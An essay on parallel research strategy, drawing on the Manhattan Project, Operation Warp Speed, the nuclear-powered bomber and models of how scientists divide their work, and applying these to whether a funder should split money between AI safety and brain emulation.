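### The Manhattan Project

An atomic bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which had to be made in nuclear reactors. In May 1942 American officials were supporting five ways of producing one or the other, and expected each to cost about $100 million. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes an argument against choosing early from James Conant, one of the project's leaders. The methods looked equally promising, but some might take six months or a year longer than others, so dropping some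 early could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

Nelson would later advise waiting for cheap prototypes, but the officials feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By November 1942 they had decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production. In October General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had asked scientists how accurate their estimate of the material needed for a bomb was. They told him it was right to within a factor of ten.

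The table uses figures from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which run to the end of 1945 and are in dollars of the time.

| Route | Cost | Eventual use |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | First step in enriching uranium |
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Second step |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Final step |
| Plutonium from the Hanford reactors | $390 million | Plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb |

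The Manhattan Project's three large routes to fissile material each cost four to five times the 1942 estimate. Officials cancelled a fifth route, which used centrifuges, in November 1942 because it had proved intractable. Scherer notes that centrifuges later became the preferred method of poorer countries, so an approach that can't meet one deadline can still suit a later one.

By the summer of 1944 the Manhattan Project was in trouble with both uranium and plutonium. The planned bomb, which fired one piece of metal into another, suited uranium, but none of the plants was enriching enough of it. The reactors were producing plutonium, but it turned out to be unsuitable for this design. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so the bomb would have fizzled.

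The Manhattan Project's leaders initially rejected thermal diffusion as a less promising way to enrich uranium. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, later suggested using the method to slightly enrich the uranium fed into the other plants. By the spring of 1945 uranium was passing through all three processes in turn, which Lenfle thinks very probably saved the uranium bomb. Thermal diffusion accounted for less than 1 per cent of the project's total cost of $1.9 billion.

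Oppenheimer also reorganised the laboratory within two weeks to concentrate on implosion, a design that uses explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. A small group had been working on it as a backup. For the next month he wanted to keep the people and equipment needed to resume the older design, in case the new measurements were wrong.

Most theories of parallel research assume that a manager starts with a fixed list of approaches and eventually picks one. Lenfle argues that the Manhattan Project succeeded partly because its leaders also combined approaches, added one late and moved staff between them. They could combine the uranium plants because all made the same product at different levels of enrichment. They also had authority over every approach and almost unlimited money.

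Uranium and plutonium both produced working bombs. If officials had known in 1942 that the plutonium route would succeed, they could have saved the $1 billion they spent on uranium plants. They could not have known this, and in mid-1944 the plutonium route looked as doubtful as the uranium one.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to produce Covid-19 vaccines within months. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the government's auditors, officials chose vaccines based on different technologies in case one had problems with safety, effectiveness, manufacturing or timing. They backed six candidates, two using each of three technologies.

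| Technology | Used in a licensed vaccine before? | Candidates | US emergency authorisation by August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | No | Pfizer/BioNTech, Moderna | Both, in December 2020 |
| Harmless virus carrying a gene | No | Janssen, AstraZeneca | Janssen, in February 2021 |
| Purified protein | Yes | Novavax, Sanofi/GSK | Neither |

A funder that backed only the proven technology would have had no authorised vaccine in August 2021. The two messenger RNA vaccines were about 95 per cent effective in their trials.

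Spreading the candidates across technologies could greatly improve the chance of success. Suppose each technology has an even chance of being suitable, and each vaccine has a 60 per cent chance of working if its technology is suitable. Six candidates using one technology have a 50 per cent chance of producing at least one success, while two from each of three technologies have an 80 per cent chance. The real candidates were less independent than in this example, because all six trained the immune system to recognise the same protein on the surface of the virus. If that protein had been a poor target, they might all have failed.

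Vaccine companies began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still under way, and in some cases the US government took on the financial risk. By March 2021 it had committed at least $20 billion, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Much of this paid for doses, so only part of it was the cost of keeping several options open. A single relief law in March 2020 provided over $2 trillion, about a hundred times as much. With losses on that scale, even a small chance of ending the pandemic earlier could justify paying for vaccines that might fail.

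The programme missed its production target of 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. The programme also does not deserve full credit for all the vaccines that worked, because the government announced support for some candidates only for manufacturing or the purchase of doses.

Having several vaccines remained useful after the first succeeded. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing the Janssen vaccine while they investigated six cases of a rare blood clot, and the country could continue vaccinating with the other two.

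### A programme that failed

These two programmes are famous for succeeding, so they provide little evidence of how often parallel research works. Scherer thinks the best-known examples of parallel research are probably not unusual, but he knows of no systematic evidence on how widely funders use it.

The American attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber is a counterexample. General Electric worked on an engine that heated air directly in a reactor, while Pratt & Whitney worked on one that carried the heat to the engine through liquid metal. No aircraft had flown on nuclear power when President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after about fifteen years and $1 billion.

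Developing two engine designs protected the nuclear aircraft programme against problems with either way of moving heat from the reactor. But both designs needed a reactor and heavy shielding on board, either could scatter radioactive material in a crash, and long-range missiles made both less useful. Funding the second engine did not reduce these risks. The programme also lasted long enough for its purpose to become doubtful, which is a danger for any funder preparing for a technology decades away.

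### Research communities without a planner

Independent scientists have no one like Groves to assign them to different approaches. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that they may divide their work better if they want personal credit than if they simply follow the most promising method.

Suppose 100 scientists must choose between two methods, only one of which can work. Method A has a 70 per cent chance of being the right one, and method B has a 30 per cent chance. If n scientists work on the right method, they have an n/(n + 10) chance of solving the problem, and each is equally likely to get the credit.

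| How scientists choose | Number on A | Number on B | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pick the likelier method | 100 | 0 | 64% |
| Each seeks the best personal chance of credit | 74 | 26 | 83% |
| A planner maximises the chance of a solution | 62 | 38 | 84% |

If everyone works on A, each scientist has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting the credit. The first to switch to B would have a 2.7 per cent chance, so ambitious scientists keep switching to B until the chances are equal. The resulting division is nearly as good as a planner could achieve, though somewhat too many scientists stay with the favourite, A.

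Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to defend the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. If repeating a discovery adds little for society, rewarding only the first discoverer can divide researchers efficiently between projects.

The results of Kitcher's and Strevens's models depend on scientists knowing how promising each method is and how many colleagues have chosen it. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) weakened such assumptions in computer simulations and found that the results did not hold up and could even reverse. This is a serious problem for research on long-run technologies, where forecasts vary widely and it is difficult even to count the researchers working on each approach.

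Competition can also attract too many people overall. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* models competing firms and finds that some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but that rivals may duplicate too much. This can happen even if each firm does less research than would be best for society, because too many firms enter.

Funders can remove the incentive to switch to a neglected method. In the example above, suppose scientists who choose B are only a fifth as likely to get funding. The first to switch then has a 0.5 per cent chance of credit instead of 2.7 per cent, so everyone does better to stay with A. Shared information can also lead researchers to choose the same methods. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that many scientific problems, and the possible approaches to them, are public knowledge. Researchers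 who read the same papers and apply to the same funders are likely to make similar choices, which may explain part of the present concentration on AI.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) examines how sharing results can make a whole research community give up on a good idea. One of his examples is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Researchers largely abandoned it after a large 1954 study failed to find the bacteria, and it revived only in the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that it was right for most ulcers. In Zollman's simulations, scientists choose between two methods, see some of their colleagues' results and switch to whichever method looks better. Communities that share less, or whose members are more stubborn, sometimes reach the right answer more reliably because they keep testing both methods for longer.

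Suppose a new treatment works for 55 per cent of patients, and the usual one is known to work for 50 per cent. Four groups each test the new treatment on 20 people and drop it if it cures fewer than half. If they pool their results and apply the same rule, there is about a 16 per cent chance that they all drop it. If each group relies on its own results, that chance is only 0.4 per cent. However, separate groups take longer to agree, and in the meantime some of them will be using the worse treatment.

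Later work has made Zollman's result look less general. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limited communication helps only when learning is especially hard, such as when there are few researchers, little data, or hardly any difference between the methods. Frey and Šešelja changed other assumptions in Zollman's model and found that the effect of communication depends heavily on the circumstances. Choosing between future technologies is certainly a hard learning problem, but that is a weak reason to tell researchers to share less. A funder can preserve variety more directly by giving a few groups long grants that do not depend on majority opinion.

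### How choosing between technologies differs

Parallel programmes try several approaches to one goal, and the funder can use whichever works. But a funder preparing for transformative technologies cannot choose which of them arrives, and good preparation for emulation does not make up for poor preparation for AI.

Suppose again that a funder can pay for three independent projects, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. If all three are attempts to make AI safe, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 per cent. If each prepares for a different technology, only the project for the technology that arrives first can help, so the chance of useful success is 30 per cent. The next table compares the two plans, counting only preparation for the technology that arrives first.

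| Chance that AI arrives first | All three projects on AI | One project on each of three technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 22% | 30% |
| 46% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 59% | 30% |

The successes of parallel research therefore support funding several approaches to AI safety more directly than they support splitting money between AI and emulation. The case for that split has to rest on the probabilities and on how quickly returns diminish.

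Parallel programmes also get feedback earlier than research on long-run technologies does. Nelson's air force learned which designs were good after 20 months, before it paid for the expensive stage. No comparable test can show which technology will transform the world first, and Sandberg's simulations suggest that a funder should usually spend little on estimating the probabilities. Researchers who choose a neglected path may wait decades to find out whether their work mattered, so the hope of being first is a weaker incentive than for an ordinary discovery.

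A funder can still commit money in stages. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* lists gaining better information and keeping options open among the benefits of parallel work, and both apply here. For emulation, a funder could begin with a small study of its consequences and agree in advance which results would justify a larger programme. One such result might be an insect emulation that correctly predicts how the insect responds when researchers silence particular neurons. If progress stalls, the funder can cut back but keep a few specialists, much as Oppenheimer kept the means to restart the plutonium gun. Oppenheimer needed that option for only a month, but a funder might have to keep it open for decades.
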